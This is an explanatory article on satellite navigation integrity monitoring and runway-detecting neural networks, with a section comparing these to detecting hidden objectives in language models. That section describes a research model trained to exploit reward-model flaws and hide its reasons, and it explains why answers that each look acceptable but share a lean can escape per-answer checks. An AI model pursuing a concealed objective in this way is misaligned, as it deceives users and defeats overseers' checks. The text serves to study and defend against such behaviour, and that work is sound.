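# Navigation integrity monitoring and the detection of subtly manipulated AI outputs

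## What integrity means, and why a plausible output can still be wrong

Integrity monitoring means checking, while a navigation system is in use, whether people can safely rely on the position it gives them. Civil aviation drove its development because pilots rely on satellite signals to land in cloud, and ships also use forms of it. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an entry in the European Space Agency's online reference on satellite navigation, defines integrity as the trust a user can place in the correctness of the system's information, including the system's ability to warn users in time when they should not use it. Artificial intelligence poses a similar problem. A language model could give answers that each look right but serve a hidden goal, and researchers have begun to ask how to detect this.

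### A false position that looked right

On the night of 4 May 2022, the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar was passing through the Great Barrier Reef under the direction of a coastal pilot, a navigator with local knowledge. The ship carried three GPS units, but a selector switch sent the output of only one to both electronic chart displays, both radars and the transponder that broadcasts the ship's position. That unit began to report false positions, probably because its antenna malfunctioned. No alarm sounded because the unit also wrongly reported that its accuracy was within acceptable limits, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland* (2024).

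The pilot compared the chart display with his own portable unit, but the two agreed because he had not configured the unit to work independently of the ship's sensors. At 03:01 the second mate cross-checked the position against the range and bearing of a light, but read both off the chart display, so the check wrongly put the ship on its planned track. Ten minutes later the pilot noticed that the same light, which shows white over safe water and red over unsafe water, was red, and he ordered a turn. When the correct position came back at 03:13, the ship's symbol jumped 1,704 metres to the east. The ship was 185 metres from the reef beacon, which ships normally clear by about 1,500 metres.

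A warning helps only if somebody acts on it. When a GPS receiver on the ferry Marco Polo lost its position off southern Sweden in October 2023, alarms sounded for ten minutes. The crew acknowledged them and did nothing more. The chart display switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed, and for the next three hours it showed the ferry on its planned route. The ferry ran aground twice. An hour after the second grounding, according to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025), the master was still telling the rescue centre that he was in 30 metres of water, while the operator there could see from the ferry's broadcast track that it appeared to be on a shoal. A similar failure occurred in 1995, when a loose antenna cable put a cruise ship's GPS receiver into dead reckoning and the ship grounded about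 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

The two recent cases differ in when the equipment gave a warning, which matters for integrity. Marco Polo's equipment gave a warning but the bridge procedures failed, while Rosco Poplar's equipment gave no warning until the ship was almost on the reef.

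### Accuracy, integrity, continuity and availability

Accuracy describes how small the errors usually are. Aviation normally states it at the 95th percentile, meaning that 95 per cent of errors must fall below some figure. Integrity concerns the rare large errors and whether the user receives a warning about them. Its requirements sit much further out in the tail of the distribution, between 99.999 and 99.9999999 per cent according to Navipedia. Integrity also gives the user a criterion for deciding, at a given moment, whether to go on using the system, whereas accuracy is a general property of that system.

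LPV-200 is a satellite-guided approach that can bring an aircraft down to 200 feet above the ground before the pilot has to see the runway. *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM, the checks a satellite receiver runs on its own measurements), gives separate requirements for accuracy and integrity. For accuracy, the vertical error must stay below 4 metres 95 per cent of the time. For integrity, the chance that the error exceeds 35 metres vertically or 40 metres horizontally, with no alert within six seconds, must be below two in ten million per approach. A system that was right to within a metre on 9,999 approaches and wrong by 100 metres on the next, with no alert, would easily meet the accuracy requirement but exceed the integrity limit by a factor of 500.

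Integrity alone is easy to achieve, because a receiver that always raised the alarm would never mislead anyone. A useful system must also provide continuity and availability. Continuity is the probability that a system working at the start of an operation keeps working until the end. For LPV-200, the international standard allows a probability of eight in a million of losing service, from any cause, in any 15 seconds. Availability is the share of time in which the system is fit to use. Both requirements conflict with integrity, and in *GNSS Integrity and Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM)*, Pullen and Joerger treat this trade-off as part of the concept itself. If engineers lower the threshold of a check, it catches smaller faults, but ordinary errors also trigger it more often, so pilots abandon more good approaches.

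### The alert limit and the decision rule

The alert limit is the largest error that an operation can safely tolerate, and it depends on what the aircraft is doing. *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO* (Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset, 2006) sets out the limits that the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted, and the table below lists some of them. The integrity risk in the last column is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and the user receives no timely warning.

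| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time allowed for the warning | Permitted integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route (widest limit) | 4 nautical miles | none | 5 minutes | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 0.3 nautical miles | none | 10 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Approach with vertical guidance (APV II) | 40 m | 20 m | 6 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach |
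| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 10–15 m | 6 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach |

A pilot cannot compare the error directly with the alert limit because nobody on board knows the error. The receiver therefore computes a protection level, which is a bound on the error. There is only a very small, specified probability that the true error exceeds this bound without a warning. The receiver calculates the bound from the satellites' positions in the sky and the expected errors, and also tests whether its spare measurements agree.

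The decision rule compares the protection level with the alert limit, both of which the user knows. The system is available while the protection level is below the alert limit. Once the protection level rises above it, the user must treat the system as unavailable, even if the position is accurate.

If the vertical alert limit is 35 metres, the protection level is 20 metres and the true error is 3 metres, the pilot can safely use the position. If the protection level rises to 40 metres while the true error stays at 3, the pilot has to give up an accurate position, which reduces availability. If the protection level is 20 metres and the true error is 25, the error exceeds the protection level but is still within the alert limit. Engineers call this misleading information. If the protection level is 20 metres and the true error is 50, it becomes hazardously misleading information, which integrity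 monitoring is meant to prevent. The pilot sees the same display in all three cases where the protection level is 20 metres. Telling them apart requires an independent record of the true position, so engineers test these systems at surveyed locations.

### Noise, faults and deliberate manipulation

A protection level is only as reliable as its assumptions about where errors come from. Noise is the scatter that is always present in measurements, caused by the receiver's electronics, signals that bounce off nearby surfaces, and small delays in the atmosphere. Engineers can measure it over long periods and describe it with a probability distribution, usually a bell curve wide enough to cover the actual distribution of errors.

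A fault is an unintended error outside that scatter, such as a runaway satellite clock or a failing antenna. A bell curve doesn't describe faults usefully, so engineers list the possible ones and give each a probability based on past experience. These probabilities help determine how many failures a monitor may miss. According to Navipedia's *RAIM* (2011), the GPS specification puts the chance of a failure at about one in 10,000 per hour, and some operations allow an integrity risk of only one in ten million per hour. A monitor for those operations may therefore miss about one failure in a thousand. If failures were a hundred times as common, the same monitor would leave a risk a hundred times the limit.

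In deliberate manipulation, an agent chooses the error and may choose one that passes the checks. The main example in navigation is spoofing, in which somebody transmits counterfeit satellite signals and the receiver reports a wrong position that "looks legitimate" (RNT Foundation, *GNSS Interference in Maritime*). Researchers have steered a yacht off course this way.

The literature does not always distinguish manipulation from faults. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, list spoofing alongside satellite clock jumps as something a receiver's checks treat as a fault. This is partly reasonable because the standard calculation already assumes that a fault has the most damaging direction and the largest size that the check could plausibly miss. But it makes this assumption for only a limited number of faulty measurements at a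 time. Traditional RAIM allows for one bad satellite because two independent failures in the same hour are very improbable. A spoofer can counterfeit every signal at once, and records of past clock failures do not give the probability that someone will try.

### How a language model is trained, and what it could hide

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. In the first stage, called pre-training, a program runs the network over enormous quantities of text, compares its predictions with the fragments that came next, and adjusts the values to improve the predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not yet reliably behave as an assistant, so developers often train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback.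 People judge sample answers, a second network called the reward model learns to imitate their judgements, and training then shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. For programming and mathematics, developers also reward answers that pass a program's checks.

All of this feedback depends on what the model writes. A high score means that an answer was good by the scorer's standard, but it doesn't indicate why the model gave that answer. Two models with different goals would get the same score whenever they gave the same answer. A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's outputs but that the model does not reveal.

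*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model that researchers at the AI company Anthropic deliberately trained to have a hidden objective. They first used invented documents to teach it that reward models have 52 particular flaws, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and never to reveal the reason. The finished model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, including sushi, and when asked why, it gave a vague answer about depth of flavour. The experiment is evidence that such a model can exist, but because the researchers put the objective there themselves, it doesn't indicate how often ordinary training produces one.

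A model biased towards chocolate is easy to catch if it puts chocolate in sushi. The bias is harder to spot when someone asks for a dessert, because chocolate cake and lemon tart are both good answers. Each recipe would be sound, so a reader who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong. The bias would show only in the proportions over many requests, and only to someone who knew what those proportions should be. Similarly, a purchasing assistant could favour one supplier for years through recommendations that were each defensible.

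The comparison with navigation is weaker for requests that have many acceptable answers. A ship has one true position at any moment, so its error is a definite distance and an alert limit can be set in metres. These requests have no single correct answer from which to measure an error. The harm comes from answers that may each be acceptable but all lean the same way.

The three causes have rough counterparts in a language model. Most systems pick each next fragment of text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, which corresponds to noise. A false statement that the model learned from its training text corresponds to a fault. A hidden objective is closest to deliberate manipulation, whether a person trained it in or it arose during training. Unlike a spoofer's transmitter, which is outside the receiver, a hidden objective is part of the same network that produces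 both the answers and the explanations of them.

### A question that experiments can answer

Navigation engineers try hard to keep a check independent of the thing it checks. Roturier and colleagues report that EGNOS, the European system that broadcasts corrections and warnings for GPS, has two independent processing chains, one checking the other, and that each uses reference stations from a different manufacturer so that one design flaw does not affect both. The second mate of Rosco Poplar, by contrast, tested the chart display against itself.

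For any technique, one can ask what it assumes about errors and whether that assumption still holds when the system being checked is the source of the error. Researchers can answer much of this experimentally by introducing a known error, running the check, and counting how often it detects the error and how often it raises a false alarm.

This work has begun for some neural networks. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a satellite receiver's fault test to a network that locates the corners of a runway in a camera image, and Beyer Bruvik and colleagues derived protection levels for the same kind of system. Both carry the mathematics over directly. The earlier extensions that Beyer Bruvik and colleagues list, to laser scanners and to cameras that locate themselves on a map, are also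 within navigation. No published work appears to compute a protection level against a hidden objective in a language model. For now, navigation integrity and language models can be linked only by comparing results that different groups obtained for different purposes, and a resemblance between those results is not evidence that a bound proved for satellites holds for text.

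## How a satellite receiver checks itself with spare measurements

A satellite receiver usually picks up more signals than it needs to work out its position, and receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses the spare ones to check the rest. The receiver compares its measurements only with each other, so it needs no ground station, but it has no outside reference to expose an error common to all the measurements.

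### Four unknowns, and why five or six satellites

Each satellite broadcasts the time it sent its signal. The receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. The receiver's own clock is cheap and runs ahead or behind by an unknown amount, and an error of one microsecond changes every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore has to solve for its clock error as well as its three position coordinates. Four satellites give just enough equations to find these four unknowns.

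With exactly four satellites, the receiver cannot check its measurements against each other. Some combination of position and clock error will fit all four perfectly even if one satellite's clock has jumped, so the receiver computes a wrong position with no sign of trouble. A fifth satellite adds an equation without adding an unknown, so if one measurement is wrong, usually no combination fits all five.

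Joerger and Pervan (2016) point out in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM* that a receiver needs five satellites to detect a fault in one of them, but six to exclude it. With five, dropping any one satellite leaves four that fit perfectly, so the receiver can't tell which one is faulty. With six, the receiver can drop each satellite in turn and test the remaining five, and only the set without the faulty satellite should pass.

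The satellites also need to be well spread across the sky. *GPS Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring*, a US transport department report written before GPS was complete, found that the satellites would occasionally be too poorly positioned for a good check for a few minutes at a time. These intervals are predictable, so a pilot relying on RAIM alone could avoid certain operations during them. Alternatively, the receiver could add a measurement from another source, such as barometric altitude. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Phase II of the GNSS Evolutionary Architecture Study* (2010), RAIM needs roughly 28 GPS satellites in orbit to support sideways guidance during an approach. About 30 were in orbit at the time, but the US Department of Defense guaranteed only 21.

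The method dates from when the United States was still launching the GPS satellites. In 1988, Parkinson and Axelrad published a check based on range residuals, and Sturza published one based on redundant measurements. In 1992, Brown set out a baseline scheme and showed that three versions of RAIM were equivalent.

### Least squares and the residual

The calculation starts from a rough position. The receiver predicts what each distance should be from there, subtracts the prediction from the measurement, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of that measurement's noise. For small corrections to the rough position, the relationship is close to a straight line, and the whole set of measurements can be written as

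z = Hx + v + f

Here z lists the scaled differences, one per satellite, and x lists the four unknown corrections. H is a table, determined by the directions to the satellites, that gives the change in each measurement when the position or the clock error changes by one unit. Each entry of the noise v has a mean of zero and, after scaling, a standard deviation of one. The fault f is zero for every healthy satellite.

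When there are more measurements than unknowns, the receiver chooses the answer that makes the sum of the squared disagreements as small as possible. This is the method of least squares, and its solution is

x̂ = Az, where A = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ

The residual r is the disagreement that remains between the measurements and this best answer. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

r = z − Hx̂ = (I − HA)(v + f)

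where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. The true position has dropped out of the right-hand side. This is why the check works at all, since the receiver can calculate how large the residual should be without knowing where it is.

If there is no fault, the sum of the squared residuals follows a chi-squared distribution, which describes the sum of the squares of independent errors drawn from a standard bell curve. The number of independent errors equals the number of spare measurements, which is four for a receiver with eight satellites and four unknowns. The receiver raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold, which engineers set from the false alarm rate they are willing to accept.

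Aviation has commonly used a false alarm rate of 1 in 15,000 for each test. This rate comes from a limit of 0.002 false alarms per hour, which the FAA study gives for RAIM when it supplements other means of navigation. Range errors change slowly, so two tests a second apart are largely the same test. If engineers count one independent test every two minutes, an hour contains 30 of them, and 0.002 divided by 30 is 1 in 15,000.

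This way of counting is only approximate. Dunik and Orejas (2024), in *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring*, showed that dividing an allowance by the number of independent samples can permit too many false alarms. For an LPV-200 approach with errors that stay correlated for about 100 seconds, the usual calculation gave an allowance of four false alarms per million samples, while their correction gives about 1.3 per million.

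### Three instruments measuring the same quantity

The same arithmetic applies to a much smaller problem, which Joerger and Pervan also use as their basic example. Three instruments measure one unknown quantity, so two of the measurements are spare. The noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, and the least-squares answer is the average. With two spare measurements, the chance that noise alone pushes the sum of squares above a threshold T is exp(−T/2), and setting this to 1 in 15,000 gives T = 19.2.

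Suppose the true value is 10. The table shows three sets of readings with the same noise in each (0.1, −0.2 and 0.0) but different faults.

| Fault | Readings | Average | Residuals | Sum of squares | Alarm | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on one instrument | 10.1, 9.8, 16.0 | 11.97 | −1.87, −2.17, 4.03 | 24.4 | Yes | 1.97 |
| 3 on one instrument | 10.1, 9.8, 13.0 | 10.97 | −0.87, −1.17, 2.03 | 6.2 | No | 0.97 |
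| 6 on all three | 16.1, 15.8, 16.0 | 15.97 | 0.13, −0.17, 0.03 | 0.05 | No | 5.97 |

When one instrument is wrong by 6, the test raises an alarm. When it is wrong by only 3, the test misses the fault, but the two accurate instruments keep the average within about 1 of the true value. When all three are wrong by 6, the average is wrong by almost 6, but the sum of squares is close to zero, so by the test's standard these are the best readings in the table. The sum of squares would be exactly the same if all three were wrong by 600.

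### Which part of a fault reaches the residual

The equation for the residual explains these results. Any fault can be split into two parts:

f = HAf + (I − HA)f

The part HAf is exactly how the measurements would change if the true position shifted by Af, so the least-squares estimate moves by Af and none of this part remains in the residual. No change in position could produce the other part, (I − HA)f, so it stays in the residual.

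For the three instruments, HAf is the average of the three faults, repeated three times. A fault of (0, 0, 6) splits into (2, 2, 2), which moves the answer by 2, and (−2, −2, 4), which the test can detect. The squares of the detectable part add up to 24, and noise accounts for the remaining 0.4 in the table. A fault of (6, 6, 6) splits into (6, 6, 6) and (0, 0, 0), so the test can't detect it.

A more sensitive threshold cannot fix this because the fault does not change the number being tested. Adding instruments with the same fault doesn't help either. A hundred instruments that all read 6 too high would agree as well as three, and their average would scatter less around the wrong value. Only a measurement whose error has a different cause can help.

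The same split applies to satellites. Faults are absorbed if they match the changes in distance that a real movement of the receiver, or a real change in its clock, would produce, so they can differ from one satellite to another. If a receiver moved 100 metres east, its distances to satellites low in the east would shrink by nearly 100 metres, its distances to those low in the west would grow by about as much, and its distance to one directly overhead would hardly change. Faults matching these changes would move the calculated position 100 metres east and leave no residual.

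Such a fault could come from a fairly mundane error in the data that ground controllers send to GPS satellites. This data includes the Earth's orientation relative to the satellites' orbits, which affects the positions the satellites broadcast. If the orientation were wrong, the Earth would in effect be rotated underneath the satellites. All the distances would still agree with one another, but the final-approach coordinates would no longer lead to the runway. The FAA study treats this as a credible fault that a consistency check within GPS would not detect. Someone who counterfeits all the signals together can deliberately produce the same kind of agreement.

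Problems on the ground have caused errors in the measurements from several satellites at once. In March 1993, according to the FAA study, the ranging errors of multiple GPS satellites grew over two weeks to as much as 40 metres because the ground control software failed to reconcile the time references of different groups of satellites. Civil users were hardly affected because the United States was then deliberately degrading the civil signal by a comparable amount. The next similar event on record was in 2002, when a wrong value in a database of atmospheric corrections caused errors of up to 16 metres on several measurements for single-frequency receivers. RAIM might have detected the errors in either case, because they didn't have to match a single false position, but even a partly consistent set of errors weakens the check.

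### The protection level

The protection level is the receiver's bound on its own error. It has one part for faults the test might miss and another for ordinary noise.

For the fault part, engineers begin with the ratio between the damage that a fault does and the evidence that it leaves. They call this the slope:

g = (error that the fault causes in the answer) ÷ (length of the residual that the fault leaves)

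The length of the residual is the square root of its sum of squares. Each satellite has a slope, which is the position error caused by a fault in its signal divided by the length of the residual that the fault produces. A steep slope means that a fault moves the position a long way but adds little to the residual. The slope depends on where the satellites are in the sky but not on the size of the fault, because doubling the fault doubles both the error and the residual. Borre (2009), in *GPS Easy Suite II*, calculated the slopes for seven visible satellites and used the steepest to set the horizontal protection level. The steepest slope usually belongs to a satellite that the others cannot easily replace. If the position could not be calculated without a particular satellite, that satellite's slope would be infinite.

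The detection boundary, λ, is the length of residual a fault must produce for the probability of a miss to fall to the permitted value. It is larger than the alarm threshold because noise can reduce the residual as well as increase it, so a fault right at the threshold would be missed about half the time.

The noise part is the standard deviation σ of the answer, multiplied by a number k that depends on how rarely noise alone may exceed the bound. Adding the two parts gives the protection level:

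PL = (steepest slope × λ) + kσ

Suppose that exactly one of the three instruments is faulty in one case out of 100, and that the designers accept a total risk of 2 in 100,000. They give half of this risk to noise and half to missed faults, the same split that Beyer Bruvik and colleagues use. The test may then miss one fault in 1,000, since 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 100 is 1 in 100,000.

A fault of size b on one instrument moves the average by b/3 and leaves a residual of length 0.82b, so the slope, the ratio of the two, is 0.41. With two spare measurements, a threshold of 19.2 and a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the detection boundary is about 7.4. Multiplying the boundary by the slope gives 3.0, which is the error in the average caused by a fault of about 9 on a single instrument. Noise adds 2.6, because the average of three readings has a standard deviation of 0.58 and a bell curve exceeds 4.42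 standard deviations in either direction about once in 100,000 times. The protection level is the sum of these two parts, about 5.6.

In the first two rows of the table, the error is well within the protection level. In the row where all three instruments share the fault, the error is 5.97, which exceeds the protection level without triggering an alarm. The calculation is correct, but it allowed for a fault on only one instrument at a time.

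### Why the possible faults must be restricted

Without that restriction, the protection level would be infinite. A fault that the answer fully absorbs leaves a residual of zero, so the slope's denominator is zero and the fault can be any size without raising the chance of an alarm. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues state this as a general property of RAIM. To get a finite protection level, engineers must list the faults they consider possible, give each a probability, and show that all other faults are rare enough to ignore.

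Conventional RAIM considers only one faulty satellite at a time. The FAA study accepts this for the operations that conventional RAIM supports, where the receiver gives no vertical guidance and the horizontal alert limit is 556 metres or more, so an error would have to be very large to be dangerous. LPV-200 approaches have much tighter limits, and the study's panel did not know how often two satellites might have errors large enough to matter at the same time.

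The list also matters when a receiver tries to exclude a fault. Suppose two of the three instruments are wrong by 6 and the readings are 10.1, 15.8 and 16.0. The sum of squares is 22.4, so the test raises an alarm. The receiver then drops each reading in turn and tests the remaining pair. With one spare measurement, the threshold for the same false alarm rate is 15.9. Both pairs that include 10.1 exceed it, but 15.8 and 16.0 differ by only 0.2 and pass. The receiver would therefore discard the only healthy instrument and report the average of the other two, 15.9.

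This is why Joerger and Pervan count wrong exclusions as part of the integrity risk. Exclusion improves continuity because a single bad satellite no longer forces a pilot to abandon the approach, but it also creates another way to get a wrong answer without warning. In this example, a receiver that only detects faults would have stopped at the alarm, which is inconvenient but safe.

### Solution separation

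Another form of RAIM, called solution separation, compares positions instead of residuals. The receiver calculates its position from all the satellites, then recalculates it for each listed fault, leaving out the satellites that fault would affect. If a fault is present, the position calculated without the affected satellites is still sound, and the position calculated from all the satellites moves away from it. The receiver raises an alarm if the distance between the all-satellite position and any of the others is too large.

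With the readings 10.1, 9.8 and 16.0, the full average is 11.97 and the average without the third instrument is 9.95, a difference of 2.02. Noise alone gives this difference a standard deviation of 0.41. If the designers divide the same false alarm rate of 1 in 15,000 among the three possible comparisons, the threshold is 1.73, so the test raises an alarm. With 13.0 as the third reading, the difference is 1.02 and there is no alarm. When all three instruments are wrong by 6, the largest difference is 0.08 and there is again no alarm. The residual test gives the same result in each case.

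The two tests differ slightly, however. With three instruments, the disagreement between the readings can be plotted as a point on a plane. Joerger and Pervan show that the residual test raises an alarm when the point lies outside a circle, and that solution separation raises one when it lies outside a hexagon. Some points near these boundaries pass one test and fail the other.

Solution separation makes the protection level easier to understand. If no alarm has sounded, the full answer lies within the threshold distance T of each partial answer. One of those partial answers excludes the fault, and its error is ordinary noise with a known standard deviation. The full answer can therefore be wrong by at most T plus that noise, whatever the size of the fault. *Advanced RAIM* combines all the listed faults in a single equation, which the receiver solves for the protection level:

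2Q(PL/σ₀) + Σ pₖ Q((PL − Tₖ)/σₖ) = permitted integrity risk

Q(u) is the chance that a standard bell-curve error exceeds u. The first term is the risk from noise when nothing is faulty, where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the answer that uses all the satellites. Each term in the sum covers one listed fault k, with its probability pₖ, its threshold Tₖ and the standard deviation σₖ of the answer that leaves out the affected satellites.

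For the three instruments, with the same fault probability and total risk as before, this equation gives a protection level of about 3.8, compared with 5.6 from the slope formula. Much of the difference is a safety margin in the slope formula, which adds an allowance for very rare noise to the allowance for the worst missed fault, although the two seldom occur together. Both bounds depend on the assumption that only one instrument is faulty, and the shared error of 5.97 exceeds both.

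### Faults that affect a whole constellation

Advanced RAIM covers more kinds of faults. Its designers want to provide vertical guidance anywhere in the world by combining GPS with other satellite systems, such as Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou. The FAA study found that 24 Galileo satellites and 21 GPS satellites would be enough. But more satellites mean more frequent faults, and each system, or constellation, has its own ground controllers, whose errors could affect all of its satellites.

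*Advanced RAIM* distinguishes narrow faults from wide ones. A narrow fault, such as a runaway clock, affects one satellite independently of the others. A wide fault affects several satellites in the same constellation through a common cause, and the faulty measurements may agree perfectly with one another. Wide faults have happened twice in GLONASS. In one case, controllers adjusted the satellites' clock reference one satellite at a time, so for a while some satellites used one reference and the rest used another.

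A receiver can guard against a fault that affects many GPS satellites at once by calculating a position from the other constellations alone. If the Earth's orientation were wrong in the GPS data, the GPS measurements would be consistent with each other but not with Galileo's. According to the FAA study, this check works only if the two systems obtain and process their orientation data independently. If both used the same wrong value from a shared source, they would give the same wrong position. Advanced RAIM's list of faults excludes those that span constellations because its designers consider them sufficiently unlikely.

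With 24 satellites from two constellations, 26 separate faults are possible, and they can occur in about 67 million combinations. The receiver checks the more probable combinations until the total probability of the rest is below a small share of the permitted risk. It then counts that remainder as if every such fault would cause a dangerous error. For example, if each satellite has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being faulty at a given moment, the chance that some pair of the 24 is faulty is about 3 in 100 million. For three or more, the chance is about 2 in a trillion, so the receiver can safely leave those combinations unchecked.

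That last step depends heavily on the faults being independent. The probability that three satellites fail at once is tiny only because it is the product of three small probabilities, and multiplying them is wrong when the faults have a common cause. Advanced RAIM therefore lists common causes separately, with their own probability.

### Where the fault probabilities come from

The probabilities for single-satellite faults come mainly from experience. According to the FAA study, the GPS constellation has about three major faults a year. Thirty satellites operate for about 263,000 satellite-hours a year, so this is roughly one fault per 100,000 satellite-hours. The published GPS performance standard sets this rate as the maximum. It defines a major failure as a range error more than 4.42 times the accuracy figure that the satellite broadcasts, without a timely alert.

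The receiver must convert a fault rate into the probability that a fault is present at a given moment. *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (Blanch, Walter and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the rate by the average time a fault lasts before controllers flag it. At one fault per 100,000 hours and an average duration of one hour, the probability is 1 in 100,000. If controllers took ten hours to respond, the probability would be ten times higher at the same fault rate. For a complete operation, the receiver must also allow for a fault that begins during the operation. With an average fault duration of one hour, this adds about 4 per cent to the probability for a 150-second approach and doubles it for a one-hour flight.

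The rate of constellation-wide faults is harder to estimate because so few occur. If a constellation ran for twenty years, or about 175,000 hours, without a wide fault, and its true fault rate had stayed constant, an engineer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 58,000 per hour. That bound is far above the integrity risk that aviation permits. *Advanced RAIM* accepts that service history cannot establish such low probabilities, so it also relies on commitments from the organisations that run the constellations. These organisations must publish limits on how often faults begin and how quickly the faults will be removed. Ground monitoring stations then compare the satellites' performance with those limits over months and years.

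These commitments are partly a matter of trust. According to the chapter, a constellation's operator is unlikely to accept liability for missing its published limits, and it is up to the authority responsible for air navigation to decide whether to believe the commitments. Blanch and colleagues describe default values in draft international standards under which the probability of a wide fault in Galileo, GLONASS or BeiDou exceeds the entire permitted risk, so a receiver has to check for those faults explicitly.

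The probabilities also depend on the setting. Aircraft usually have a clear view of the sky, but in a city, buildings block and reflect signals and can cause errors on several satellites at once. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels*, combined Advanced RAIM with motion sensors on a road vehicle and listed every fault that could occur alone and every pair that could occur together. In two drives, the error stayed within the protection level whenever the system declared that level valid, though it reached up to 96 per cent of it. The errors changed so slowly that successive measurements were far from independent, and the team concluded that the results were consistent with the protection level but could not validate the integrity risk.

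A protection level therefore depends on records of past faults as much as on the geometry of the satellites. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues apply the formulas to a neural network that locates a runway. They have no comparable record for their network, so they assume a fault probability.

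## A neural network that finds the runway

An aircraft can work out its position from a camera image of a runway, which could help when satellite signals are missing or unreliable. The runway's shape in the image depends on where the camera is, so a computer that knows the runway's real dimensions can calculate the camera's position. Engineers generally use a neural network to find the runway in the image, and the network can be badly wrong while assigning high confidence to its answer. A group at Stanford University, supported by the Airbus unit A³, has adapted the integrity checks used in satellite receivers to this problem, and its work is the clearest case of navigation integrity methods carrying over to a neural network.

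### From an image to a position

A network marks the four corners of the runway in the image. A conventional program then uses the runway's size to search for the aircraft position and orientation from which the corners would appear at those points. There are six unknowns: three position coordinates and the angles of roll, pitch and yaw. Each corner supplies a horizontal and a vertical pixel coordinate, so four corners give eight measurements.

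Valentin and colleagues worked with images of about 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, in which the runway often fills only a small area. They cut each image down to a crop of 224 by 224 pixels that contained the runway. On a real aircraft, another program would have to find that crop. The network turns the crop into a coarse grid and, for each corner, gives every cell (i, j) a score h(i, j). It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

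P(i, j) = exp(h(i, j)) ÷ (sum of exp(h) over all cells)

The estimated corner is the weighted average of the cells' positions. If one cell has a weight of 0.75 and its neighbour has 0.25, the estimate lies a quarter of the way from the first to the second, so the result can be much finer than the grid. Three networks had average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels with this method, and 1.5 to 10.6 pixels with a conventional output layer.

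Small pixel errors matter because the runway is far away. A runway of width W seen from a distance d is about fW/d pixels wide in the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. For a 25-millimetre lens and pixels 3.4 micrometres across, f is about 7,350. A runway 50 metres wide then spans 368 pixels from 1 kilometre away and 184 pixels from 2 kilometres. A one-pixel error in the width changes the estimated distance by about 3 metres at 1 kilometre and 11 metres at 2 kilometres, because the error grows with the square of the distance. The full calculation is more sensitive to pixel errors because it also estimates the aircraft's orientation. When the aircraft faces the runway head-on, moving forwards and pitching the nose change the image in nearly the same way.

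The network also outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate, as an estimate of its own error. The training penalty rises with the size of the error relative to this standard deviation, and with the standard deviation itself. The penalty is therefore lowest when the network predicts small standard deviations for easy images and large ones for hard images.

These uncertainties are useful only if they are well calibrated, meaning that they match the actual errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68 per cent should fall within one standard deviation and 95 per cent within two. Valentin and colleagues found that their network came close to this but was slightly overconfident, and suggested increasing each predicted standard deviation by about 20 per cent. Calibration alone is not enough, because a network that always gave the same large uncertainty could also be well calibrated.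 This network's typical standard deviation was about one pixel, in line with the actual errors.

### Testing whether any position fits the corners

Eight measurements and six unknowns leave two measurements to spare, so the residual test works as it does for satellites. The program finds the best-fitting position and orientation, calculates where the runway's corners should appear from there, and compares them with the corners the network marked. It divides each difference by the stated uncertainty and raises an alarm if the sum of the squared results is too large.

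For a rectangular runway, the test in effect uses the two spare measurements to check whether the marked points correspond to a figure with square corners and the right ratio of length to width. One image from a camera of known focal length is enough for this, because it fixes the angles and proportions of any flat four-sided figure whose opposite sides are parallel. A badly misplaced corner will usually make the angles or the ratio wrong.

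Valentin and colleagues tried the test on Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD), a public set of runway images labelled with the positions of the runway's four corners. They used 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. On the validation images, the sums of squares closely followed the chi-squared distribution that the theory predicts for a system with no faults.

In one image, the network had put the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, which the team describes as a common type of failure. To test fault detection, they simulated the same mistake in every validation image by moving the far end 184 metres closer and recalculating the sum of squares. The faulty cases separated clearly from the normal ones, because no aircraft position makes a runway look that much shorter without also changing its other proportions.

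This is good evidence that the test works for a large error of that kind, but it doesn't show the smallest error the test would catch or how often the network makes such mistakes. The network may also perform less well at unfamiliar airports. Valentin and colleagues describe a random split between training and validation images. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, put all the LARD images of a given runway in the same set, because pictures of the same runway are so similar that a random split leaks information between sets. If Valentin and colleagues' two sets shared runways, their accuracy and calibration figures are probably optimistic for new runways.

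### Adding a protection level

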